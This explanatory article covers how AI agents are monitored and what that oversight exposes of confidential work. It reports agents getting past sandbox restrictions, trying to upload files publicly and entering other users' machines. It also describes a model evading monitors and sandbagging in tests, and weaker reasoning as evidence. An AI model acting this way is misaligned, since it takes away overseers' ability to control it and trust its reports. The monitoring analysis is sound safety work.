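# Confidentiality and the Oversight of AI Agents

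## Why overseeing an agent exposes confidential work

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, running commands or editing files. Companies use agents to write software, search records and handle office work, often with nobody watching each step. Overseeing an agent means finding out what it did, or is about to do, and stepping in when its conduct is harmful or goes beyond its instructions. The main evidence is the transcript, which is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's visible reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and its outputs. An agent working inside an organisation handles that organisation's material, so anyone who oversees it by reading the transcript also reads source code, passwords, customer records and sometimes legal advice.

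### One run at a bank

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer at a bank asks a coding agent to fix a bug that sends some standing orders twice when the payment date falls on a weekend. The code is in a private repository, which stores a program's files and their history. The bank is the customer, the organisation that deploys the agent on its own work. The model behind the agent runs on the servers of a provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The agent reads the code, finds the database settings in a configuration file, queries the database for the affected payments and writes a fix. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change after a colleague reviews it.

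| Step | What the transcript records | What is confidential in it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sets the task | The instruction, with a complaint pasted in from the support desk | A customer's name and account number |
| The agent searches the repository | The search commands and the full text of each file it opens | The bank's source code, including fraud checks that sit near the bug |
| The agent reads the configuration file | The whole file | The database's address, user name and password |
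| The agent queries the database | The command, with the password in it, and the rows that come back | The password again, and the names and payments of forty customers |
| The agent edits the code and runs tests | The changed lines, the test output and the reasoning behind the change | More source code, and perhaps a customer's row copied into the reasoning |
| The agent opens the pull request | A title and a description of the fault | An account of a flaw that is still live in the payment system |

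Every step here is a reasonable part of fixing the bug, but the password still appears twice, once in a tool result and once in a command the agent wrote. A filter that deleted only file contents would miss the second copy.

Agents on a developer's machine often run near files and credentials and can reach production systems (the live systems that serve customers), according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor. A user can also expose sensitive material to an agent by accident. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, from the newsletter Data Leverage, gives the example of a user who starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a documents folder and asks for help building a note-taking app. The agent looks through the existing notes, which include a medical record the user had forgotten about.

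Much of this exposure comes before any oversight. The model chooses its next step from the text of the run so far, so each tool result must be sent to wherever the model runs. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, but according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. If the bank uses a hosted model, the password and the forty customers' rows reach the provider whether or not anybody monitors the run. Oversight adds further readers, further copies or longer storage, and those are the drawbacks to count against it.

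### What a monitor does with the transcript

A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts and flags conduct that needs attention. It receives all or part of a transcript and a description of the conduct to look for, and returns a verdict, often a score with a short explanation. In the bank's run, it might have to judge whether the agent had permission to use that password, whether it queried the live database when a test copy would have done, and whether the rows went anywhere they shouldn't have. The evidence for each judgment is in or right beside the confidential lines, so the bank can't just withhold the confidential parts of the transcript.

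A flag usually leads to escalation, in which a stronger monitor or a person takes a closer look. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of escalation that OpenAI has built for its own internal traffic. The first layer uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on the model's internal signals instead of its text. The later layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. These layers matter for confidentiality because a person need not read every run that a machine has read.

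The number of runs escalated depends on the monitor's recall, which is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs it flags. Suppose the bank's agents make 10,000 runs a week and ten of them are harmful. A monitor with 80% recall flags eight of the ten. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about a hundred of the 9,990 harmless runs, so more than nine in ten flagged runs are harmless. If a person opens each flagged transcript, they see customer data and source code from about a hundred runs a week that they had no need to read. Setting the monitor to flag more readily generally raises both rates, so catching more harmful runs also means more needless disclosure.

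### Checking before an action and reviewing afterwards

A check before an action can stop it from taking effect. The oldest form is a person clicking "approve". By default, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. OpenAI found something similar in internal traffic from Codex, its own coding agent, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". That is close to allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as it can run a test.

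Both companies have since handed much of this checking to a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs, looking for destructive actions such as mass file deletion. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that this was the default setting by August 2026. The system returned to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before action among the safeguards for its always-on personal agents.

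Some of these checks don't need the full transcript. The Decoder reports that the Claude Code classifier works from the context of the conversation but deliberately receives no tool results, as a precaution against malicious content. In the bank's run, it would get the database query and the password inside the command, but not the rows that came back. The precaution therefore also helps confidentiality, by keeping the largest block of customer data from the classifier.

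Codex narrows the check differently. Its agent works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the networks it can reach, and a separate reviewer checks only requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's examples are network requests that the sandbox blocks and file edits outside the permitted folders. When the reviewer refuses a request, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. If the bank's sandbox let the agent read everything in the repository, the agent could open the configuration file without review. A review would happen only when the agent tried to connect to the database, and by then the password would already be in the transcript.

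A review after the run can cover all of it, including the rows, the test output and the outcome. Some misconduct is visible only across the whole run. For example, if an agent carries on after somebody has told it to stop, the later action may look harmless to a checker that doesn't have the earlier message. After limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had observed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories (the full course of a run) before restoring it.

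A review after an action may come too late to prevent harm, though one that starts while the agent is still working can cut a bad run short. Later review is also worse for confidentiality, because somebody has to keep the transcript until the reviewer gets to it, whereas a check before an action can work on text that the system discards when the run ends. Monitors can also leave their own records. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex by default keeps the transcripts of its review sessions in a folder on the user's machine. That folder may contain whatever confidential text went into a review.

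### Who might read the record

For the bank's one bug fix, the possible readers are these:

- The developer who started the run. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the developer's machine in plain text, for 30 days by default, as Anthropic documents. Anyone who gets into the laptop can read them.
- The bank's security team. OpenAI (2026), writing about its own use of Codex, lists what such a team has to govern: what agents can access, when a person must approve, which systems they may interact with, and what telemetry (automatically collected activity data) exists to explain their behaviour.
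- The provider, which receives the text in order to run the model and may run monitors over it.
- A cloud host. A bank can reach Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where the host manages the encryption keys unless the bank chooses to control them itself. Microsoft's service, by contrast, routes requests to Anthropic's own infrastructure, so the name on the invoice doesn't settle where the text goes.
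- A monitoring vendor, a separate company that the bank pays to read transcripts. If the vendor runs its monitor on its own servers, the text goes to a company that had no part in the run.
- An outside assessor. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, under protocols that include a secure on-site environment. Someone who tests a monitor on real traffic may need to read transcripts that the monitor flagged, and some that it passed.
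- A court or regulator, which may order whoever holds the record to hand it over.

A customer's own oversight can create a copy of confidential work that outlasts the provider's ordinary one. Anthropic offers organisations a Compliance API, through which their reviewers can obtain records of activity. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, session transcripts from users' machines that are available through this API are stored for six years by default, compared with a standard 30 days for commercial Claude Code data. A bank that sets up oversight for its own security team may therefore create a record that a court can demand years later.

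### Sending, storing, reading and training

Discussions of AI and privacy often treat four separate acts as one. A company can promise not to do one of them while doing the other three.

Sending the text puts it on another party's machines. Encryption in transit protects it from eavesdroppers but not from the recipient, who has to decrypt it to run the model. Small pieces of a run can also go to places the customer didn't expect. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist. Anthropic notes that this happens even when the customer gets the model through another company's cloud, unless the customer turns the check off.

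Storing, or retention, means keeping prompts and outputs after the provider has answered the request. The standard retention period for commercial Claude Code accounts is 30 days. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store this text after processing, though Anthropic's *Zero data retention* makes exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse. The bank still sends its password to the provider under such a promise, which covers only what happens to the text afterwards.

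Automated reading also needs to be distinguished from human reading, because a program can process a transcript that no employee opens. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a system that automatically examines content for misuse across related interactions. The system sends OpenAI a safety signal, a short alert that gives the category and severity of the suspected activity. OpenAI's staff do not get the text even when the system flags it, with a stated exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse. By contrast, Google warned individual users of its command-line coding agent not to submit anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see", in terms that Data Leverage quoted in January 2026.

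Training means using the text to change a future model. Anthropic does not train generative models on code or prompts from commercial Claude Code accounts unless the customer opts in. On consumer accounts, the user chooses whether to allow training, and Anthropic stores the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they decline. A bank developer who uses a personal subscription at work may therefore put the bank's code under different terms from those its lawyers negotiated. Providers have good reason to want coding transcripts. Data Leverage argues that a transcript holds the request, the relevant files, the finished code and evidence of whether it worked, and that it also captures how a person solves problems, which redaction cannot remove.

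One feature of Claude Code shows that a provider can receive, store and read a user's text without training on it. After a session, the program may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript to improve the product. If the user agrees, the program removes known patterns of keys and tokens and uploads the transcript with source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic then keeps it for up to six months and says it cannot train models on it. A bank that asked its provider only "do you train on our data?" would get a truthful no, but wouldn't learn whether its data was sent, stored or available to read.

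### Why the trade-off is not fixed

A monitor that reads more of a run has more evidence to judge it by. The most capable models tend to make the strongest monitors, and they mostly run on their providers' servers. An organisation that wants the strongest oversight is therefore under pressure to disclose the most, and keeping every transcript in-house often means using a weaker monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that some recent deployments of frontier models required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring, and that this conflicted with the customers' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

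But more oversight need not mean more disclosure. How much the bank discloses depends on what it sends, where the monitor reads it, how long anyone keeps it and who can open it, and the bank can change each of these somewhat independently. It could replace customers' names before sending a transcript out. It could run a first monitor on its own machines and send out only the runs that this monitor flags, or use confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-isolated memory designed to keep out the machine's operator. It could delete unflagged transcripts within days, and let an outside company receive alerts while only the bank's own staff can open the text. Each choice has a drawback. For instance, if the provider gets only an alert's category and severity, the bank has to find out whether the alert was a mistake.

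Some of the exposure can be avoided without withholding anything the monitor needs. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy handles the sign-in to GitHub, a service that hosts code repositories, so the user's GitHub credentials never enter the machine on which the agent works. With a similar arrangement for its database, the bank could have let the agent run the same query without giving it the password, which no monitor would have needed to judge the run, but the forty customers' rows would still be in the transcript.

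## What a monitor catches, and how much it needs to read

The companies that build AI models also use agents heavily in their own work, and two have published some account of how they monitor those agents. Confidentiality hardly limits this monitoring, because the same company owns the code, runs the model and employs the reviewers. The monitors can read everything, so their results show roughly what the bank would lose by withholding part of each transcript.

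### How OpenAI watches its own agents

In 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups. The monitor received the agent's whole context, including all messages, tool results, actions, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Higher-severity cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

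SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system read tens of millions of runs over five months. No real run triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming (the sustained pursuit of a hidden aim). About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one run in ten thousand, triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. At that rate, the bank's 10,000 weekly runs would produce at most about one moderate alert a week.

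Most of the misconduct came from agents that were too eager to finish a task and tried to get around restrictions. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers of its account thought the agent was trying to stop the loop. A reviewer who saw only the last reply would not have known about the loop and would probably have suspected something worse than either explanation.

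A monitor also needs to see the agent's instructions. Before OpenAI paused the long-running model, it had told the model to post its results from a public training benchmark only to Slack, an internal chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's rules for entrants and opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository. To do so, it got past sandbox restrictions, which a monitor might have flagged even without seeing the instruction. But opening a pull request is ordinary work for a coding agent, and it was wrong here only because of the earlier instruction.

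OpenAI tested its new whole-run monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which this model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is a rough test, because the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. In one missed case, an agent found a machine missing, logged in to the same user's other machines, and then tried and failed to enter some of other employees' machines. That may be minor inside an AI company's computing cluster, but a bank would probably not consider it minor if an agent tried to open the records of customers unrelated to its task. A bank should therefore check how a provider grades severity before relying on the grades.

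OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's controls into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff can use it, then monitors its behaviour closely. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, reads whole runs including the reasoning, and pages people who can stop the work.

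OpenAI runs a parallel monitoring system on all tool-using work that outside customers do with Astra. Customers' agents now get much the same scrutiny as OpenAI's own, but their transcripts don't belong to OpenAI. Monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing OpenAI needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, though a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

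### What the published figures leave out

A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of what it should. OpenAI's main public evidence that its monitor does this was that it had flagged every case employees reported independently. Anthropic has published a different measure, the rate at which its monitors flag synthetic attacks. These are transcripts that testers write to include the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take.

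*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that neither figure lets an outsider judge how well the monitoring works. The paper uses "offline monitoring" to mean review after the agent has acted. GovAI knew of no company besides these two that had published anything about such monitoring.

Its objection to OpenAI's figure is that employees may notice only obvious misconduct, in which case a monitor could match them perfectly and still miss everything subtle. Its objection to Anthropic's figure is that the published rate covers only the first step, flagging a transcript. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before it reaches a person.

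An invented example shows how large the gap could be. A company runs 100 synthetic attacks through its monitoring, and the first monitor flags 95. Later filters dismiss 35 of those as harmless, so 60 reach a reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 48 of them as serious. The company could truthfully publish a flagging rate of 95%, although fewer than half of the attacks led to any response. The overall rate is a product of the rates at each step:

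share of attacks acted on = share monitored × share flagged × share passed on by later filters × share the reviewer escalates

GovAI recommends that companies do five things, and the first three would supply most of the terms in that product:

- Report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment. An average can hide a gap. If OpenAI's unmonitored 0.1% is mostly local setups, then anybody running agents locally has much less than 99.9% coverage. A tenth of a percent of ten million runs is also ten thousand runs.
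- Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to human review.
- Report the fraction of those that reviewers then escalate.
- Report the time between an attack and its detection. OpenAI's 30 minutes describes how fast cases reached people, which is only part of this delay.
- Make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that companies fear, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

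The last recommendation is hard to follow without exposing confidential information. Invented transcripts contain no customer data, so testers can share them freely. But the more closely a test resembles the bank's real runs, the more of the bank's real code and records it has to use.

OpenAI's October 2026 account of its layered system covers comparisons of its monitor with employee reports, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, it worked solely from the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*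 that the review was relatively lightweight and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR expected later reviews to run on different terms.

One way to get better evidence is to let evaluators work inside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for them to test. The first three are that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and that they can be trusted. The third matters because developers often build monitors from their own models, and a fault in a model may also be present in the copy that checks it. OpenAI partly addresses this by reading each run several times with different monitors, including older models. This discloses little more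 when it happens inside one company, but a bank that wanted a second opinion from another provider's model would have to send its transcripts to that provider.

### Outputs, actions and reasoning

The laboratories give their monitors everything. A bank could give a monitor less, most obviously by sending only some parts of each run. Some parts are much more confidential than others, as the standing-order bug shows.

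| What the monitor reads | What it receives in the bank's run | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The final output | The changed code and the description of the fault | Whether the fix looks sound, but not how the agent arrived at it |
| The instructions and the reasoning | The support complaint, and whatever the agent copied into its reasoning | What the agent gave as its plan and its grounds |
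| The instructions, actions and tool results | The source code, the password and the forty customers' rows | What the agent opened, changed and sent |
| The full context | All of this | Whether the stated plan and the actions agree |

The final output is the least informative part of what a monitor can read. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly to do more computing without writing more text. The prompts contained a cue that could influence the answer, and each monitor read only the reasoning, only the "action" (in these tasks, just the final answer with a brief explanation), or all messages. Monitors that read only the action did much worse than the other two kinds.

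The researchers then compared answers to identical prompts at loop depths of 4, 6 and 8. In several examples from one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the answer got shorter as the depth increased and no longer mentioned the cue, even though the prompt asked for an explanation. The reasoning still stated the connection. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't take them as evidence of deliberate concealment. The bank would have a similar problem if its monitor read only pull requests, because an agent's description of a fix can leave out how it got the data even if nobody meant to hide it.

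Actions are much better evidence than a final answer when the harm lies in the action itself. A command that deletes a database is dangerous whatever the agent wrote beforehand. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning, using runs from ControlArena, a set of simulated environments in which an agent may pursue a harmful side task alongside its assigned one. Access to the reasoning improved detection when the agent revealed the side task there but not in its tool calls. The researchers still used actions alone as their main setting, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing. They treat reasoning as a useful supplement when it is available and trustworthy.

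OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra, using three monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the comparison and quotes the system card at length. One monitor read the inputs and the reasoning. Another read the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. A third read the full context, as OpenAI's production monitoring does. OpenAI measured each monitor's recall in ordinary conditions and in tests that encouraged the model to avoid detection.

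The monitor that read only reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was still nearly perfect on some tests. The monitor that read actions did better than before, according to the essay. Its author expects action monitoring to catch most of the more destructive behavior, but not sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A sandbagging agent may take no forbidden action, and its weak result looks like a genuine failure. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

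What a monitor needs to read therefore depends on the misconduct the customer is worried about. If the bank mainly fears deleted records or data sent to the wrong place, a monitor that reads the agent's actions may be enough. If it fears that an agent reviewing its fraud checks might knowingly overlook a flaw, the monitor has more need to see the agent's reasoning, and even that may not be enough. In both cases, a monitor that reviews one run at a time will miss patterns that only appear across many requests or accounts. All these comparisons used original text, so they don't show how well a monitor would work with a summary or a redacted copy.

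Leaving out the reasoning would also do little for confidentiality. Most of the confidential material is in the actions and their results, so a bank that already sends those reveals little more by adding the reasoning. A monitor that read only the instructions and the reasoning would receive far less confidential material. Because the reasoning reveals so little, it is important to know how long it will remain good evidence.

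### Why reasoning helps, and why it can mislead

Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without reasoning in writing. If such a task is harmful, the model has to write something about it that a monitor can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) turns this into a condition: whenever a model succeeds in a misaligned action that requires reasoning, the written reasoning must contain the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read.

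*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives the minimum mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt, that a monitor needs to reach a desired accuracy. This quantity measures how much the reasoning adds to what a reader can already infer about the output from the prompt. The paper also argues that practical monitors of reasoning can outperform practical monitors of outputs. A perfect monitor might work out from the bank's finished code alone that a change was malicious, but a real one has limited time and ability, and is more likely to work this out if the agent has written down what the change is for.

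One of OpenAI's tests fits this account. Astra had to solve an unrelated maths problem alongside its assigned task without alerting the monitor. It could solve the problems, but a full-context monitor that had been told to look for irrelevant maths detected this work every time. That instruction made detection easier than it usually is, but the result still supports OpenAI's view that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

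The condition can fail in more than one way. A model may not write its reasoning down, or may write it in a form nobody can read. The text may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* points out that faithfulness and monitorability are separate properties. An agent's account of its reasons could be wrong in many details and still mention the one fact that a monitor needs. A model can also write out a safe plan and then produce something harmful, which is one reason to compare its reasoning with its actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

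Astra's results suggest that this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol did and has more control over what it writes there. In one test of that control, on reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors catching it. Those conditions were artificial, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

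In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misconduct as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning will also get fewer flags for the same conduct, and the count alone cannot separate the two effects. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises this objection to several of the system card's results that depend on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI revised the card within a week to add that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of its monitoring.

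OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) adds evidence of the trend. It examines two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better basic language modelling and some changes of architecture increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI also tries to avoid grading a model's reasoning during training, since enough grading could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well.

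*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that effort to preserve reasoning makes sense only while it materially improves a monitor's performance over actions alone, and that developers should disclose when that gap shrinks. The gap can shrink because monitors have got better at judging actions, which is good, or because the reasoning has become uninformative, which is bad. In both cases the customer has to rely more on actions and tool results, which contain most of its confidential material. If the trend in Astra continues, reasoning, which exposes the least confidential material, will weaken as evidence before actions and tool results do.

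### Why most alerts expose innocent work

Suppose that giving the bank's monitor the full context raises its recall from the 80% assumed earlier to 90%. With the same 10,000 runs a week and the same 1% false positive rate, the monitor now flags nine of the ten harmful runs and still about 100 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call precision, is:

precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

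A reviewer would open about twelve transcripts for each harmful one. The better monitor catches one more harmful run a week than the old one, but it exposes just as many innocent runs to the reviewer, because that number depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The next table varies one factor at a time.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
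|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% recall, 1% false positives | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false positives | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| First row, then a second monitor that keeps 8 of the 9 true alerts and dismisses 90 of the 100 false ones | 8 | 10 | 44% |

Cutting a monitor's false positives helps the people whose data is in harmless runs far more than even perfect recall would. Sometimes giving the monitor more to read reduces false positives. For example, it is less likely to flag a query to the live database if it can see the developer's instruction to make that query. If a bank removes the instruction to protect a customer's name, the monitor may raise a false alarm, and a person then opens the whole transcript. Giving the monitor more text can therefore reduce how much people read, provided the bank is willing to share that text with the monitor's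 operator.

Published results suggest that false alarms are a real problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models reviewed logs from agents. GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. But the study found 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, compared with the bank's 8%. Precision depends on how common misconduct is, so a customer whose agents rarely misbehave should expect a lower figure from an equally good monitor.

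This can be hard to see from research scores. AUROC, a common one, summarises the balance between recall and false positives over every possible setting of the monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* also reports a stricter version that counts only settings with a false positive rate up to 20%. At 20%, the bank's monitor would still flag about 2,000 innocent runs each week. A buyer would learn more from the recall at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, or at whatever rate its reviewers could handle.

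The usual remedy is a second monitor, shown in the last row of the table. It keeps 90 innocent transcripts a week away from human readers, but it also discards one of the nine true alerts. GovAI wants companies to report this loss. A customer can't judge whether the gain in privacy is a fair trade for it without knowing how many false alerts and how many true ones the filter removes.

Review by AI also has limits. When METR investigated a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR delegated much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. The investigators still doubted whether the AI had reported the agents' conduct correctly. A person has to read some of the transcripts to settle such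 doubts.

Reviewing the runs that the monitor did not flag raises the same difficulty. After the bank's monitor has flagged its 109 runs, about 9,890 remain, and one of them is harmful. A reviewer who opens 100 of these at random has about a 1% chance of finding it and will read at least 99 innocent transcripts. The bank would have to read a large part of its own confidential work to measure its monitor's recall this way, which is a good reason to use synthetic attacks despite their faults.

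## Tracing where agent data goes and what exposure costs

The bank should find out who already receives its data before it decides how much of a transcript a monitor may read. The standing-order fix sent the database password to the model provider even though no monitor was involved, and text also leaves a developer's machine by routes other than model requests.

### Mapping the routes

| Route | What it might carry in the bank's run | Where to look |
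|---|---|---|
| Model requests | The instruction, the opened files, the password and the customers' rows | Traffic from the developer's machine |
| Telemetry | Session identifiers, tool names, timings and sometimes file paths | The same traffic, with telemetry on and then off |
| File uploads | Files the agent never opened, and their history | The same traffic, searched for text from unopened files |
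| Third-party tool servers | A customer's name in a query to an outside ticketing service | The agent's list of connected tools, and the requests to each |
| Logging services | Error reports, command output or whole sessions | The settings of the bank's own log collectors, which may forward copies |
| The monitor | Whatever it reads, plus its verdicts and its own logs | The place where it runs and the place where it stores results |

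To fill in such a table from evidence, the bank can run a test with nothing real in it:

1. Build a repository of invented files on a spare machine. Put a unique marker in each file, and add some fake credentials.
2. Send all of the machine's traffic through an intercepting proxy.
3. Give the agent an ordinary task. Then start a fresh session and tell it to open no files.
4. Search the captured traffic for the markers and note which address received each one.
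5. Change one privacy setting and repeat, then do the same for the next setting.
6. Ask each recipient who else gets the data and how long they keep it.
7. Run the test again after updates.

An intercepting proxy can read these encrypted requests because the tester installs its certificate on the machine, which makes the agent accept the proxy as the destination. The proxy decrypts each request, records it, encrypts it again and passes it on. The tester can then see the address, the size, the full content and the server's response. A settings page gives only the vendor's description of a control, and that control may affect only what happens to data after it arrives, not what the program sends.

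### Seven agents in 2025

Chaser Systems, which sells a network firewall, used this method on seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Pye's *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* describes giving each agent the same jobs, such as adding a leaderboard to a small game, connecting it to a database and listing the contents of a file of cloud credentials. Some components ignored the editors' proxy settings, so Pye confined each agent to a network whose only way out was the proxy.

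Most of the agents sent the whole history of prompts and tool results again with every request, so by the end of a run the first prompt had been sent about a hundred times. In the bank's case, the agent would send the password outside the bank again at every step after it opened the configuration file.

The choice of model didn't determine who handled the text either. Pye selected Claude in Junie, an agent from the software company JetBrains, but Junie also used a small OpenAI model to summarise its steps and sent all prompts through JetBrains' servers.

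The privacy settings had mixed effects. With telemetry switched off, GitHub Copilot still contacted three telemetry addresses. Its requests to two of them were empty apart from headers with a client identifier and version details, while traffic to the third seemed unaffected. Pye found no difference in Cursor's telemetry with Privacy Mode on or off, and Cursor uploaded files in both modes. Where Pye could block the telemetry addresses, the agents kept working. The study recommends network-level controls, which Chaser Systems sells, but the Copilot result supports the advice. All these products have changed since, so the findings don't show how current versions behave, but they are a reason to test them.

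### The Grok Build case

In July 2026 a researcher found a much larger gap between what xAI's agent Grok Build needed and what it sent. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI, also called SpaceXAI, had marketed the agent with a claim that a session transmitted nothing from the user's codebase.

The evidence comes from *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), by an independent researcher who goes by cereblab. The researcher tested version 0.2.93 on an ordinary consumer account, using a proxy and a repository of marked files much like the test above, and found that data left through two channels.

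One channel carried the model requests. When Grok read a settings file containing a fake key and a fake database password, it sent both to xAI unredacted. That was partly expected of a cloud agent, but Grok also included the same secrets in a session archive that it uploaded for storage.

The other channel carried the repository. The researcher told Grok to reply "OK" and open no files, but Grok still uploaded a bundle containing every tracked file and the full history of changes. cereblab rebuilt the repository from the captured traffic and found the marker from a file that Grok had been told not to open. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

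In a test on 12 GB of random files, the storage channel had moved 5.10 GiB when cereblab stopped the capture, about 27,800 times as much as the 192 KB of model requests. The uploads continued even after the account hit its usage limit for the model. The commit history makes this worse for a company like the bank, because it still contains a password that somebody committed years ago and later deleted.

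The researcher at first thought the large uploads had failed, because an early measurement of a single process showed less than 1 MB leaving the machine. But a separate process was doing the uploading, and some of the data may have gone to Google's storage service without passing through xAI's own address. A tester who watches only the agent's main process, or only the vendor's known addresses, could make the same mistake.

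Four different controls affected the data, and the one that most users would have tried first did nothing to stop the upload.

| Control | Who sets it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | The user | Governed training. With it off, Grok still uploaded the whole repository. |
| The privacy command | The user | Governed retention. When cereblab tested it, it did not block what Grok sent. |
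| A local option to disable codebase uploads | A user who knows it exists | Stopped the repository upload in tests by another user, who reported them in a comment on the write-up. |
| A flag on xAI's servers | xAI | Stopped the uploads on 13 July, with no update to the program. |

The user who tested the local option had first reported that some related options did nothing, but withdrew the claim after finding that other settings on the test machine had overridden them. Even someone who reads logs and edits configuration files can misjudge which setting is in effect.

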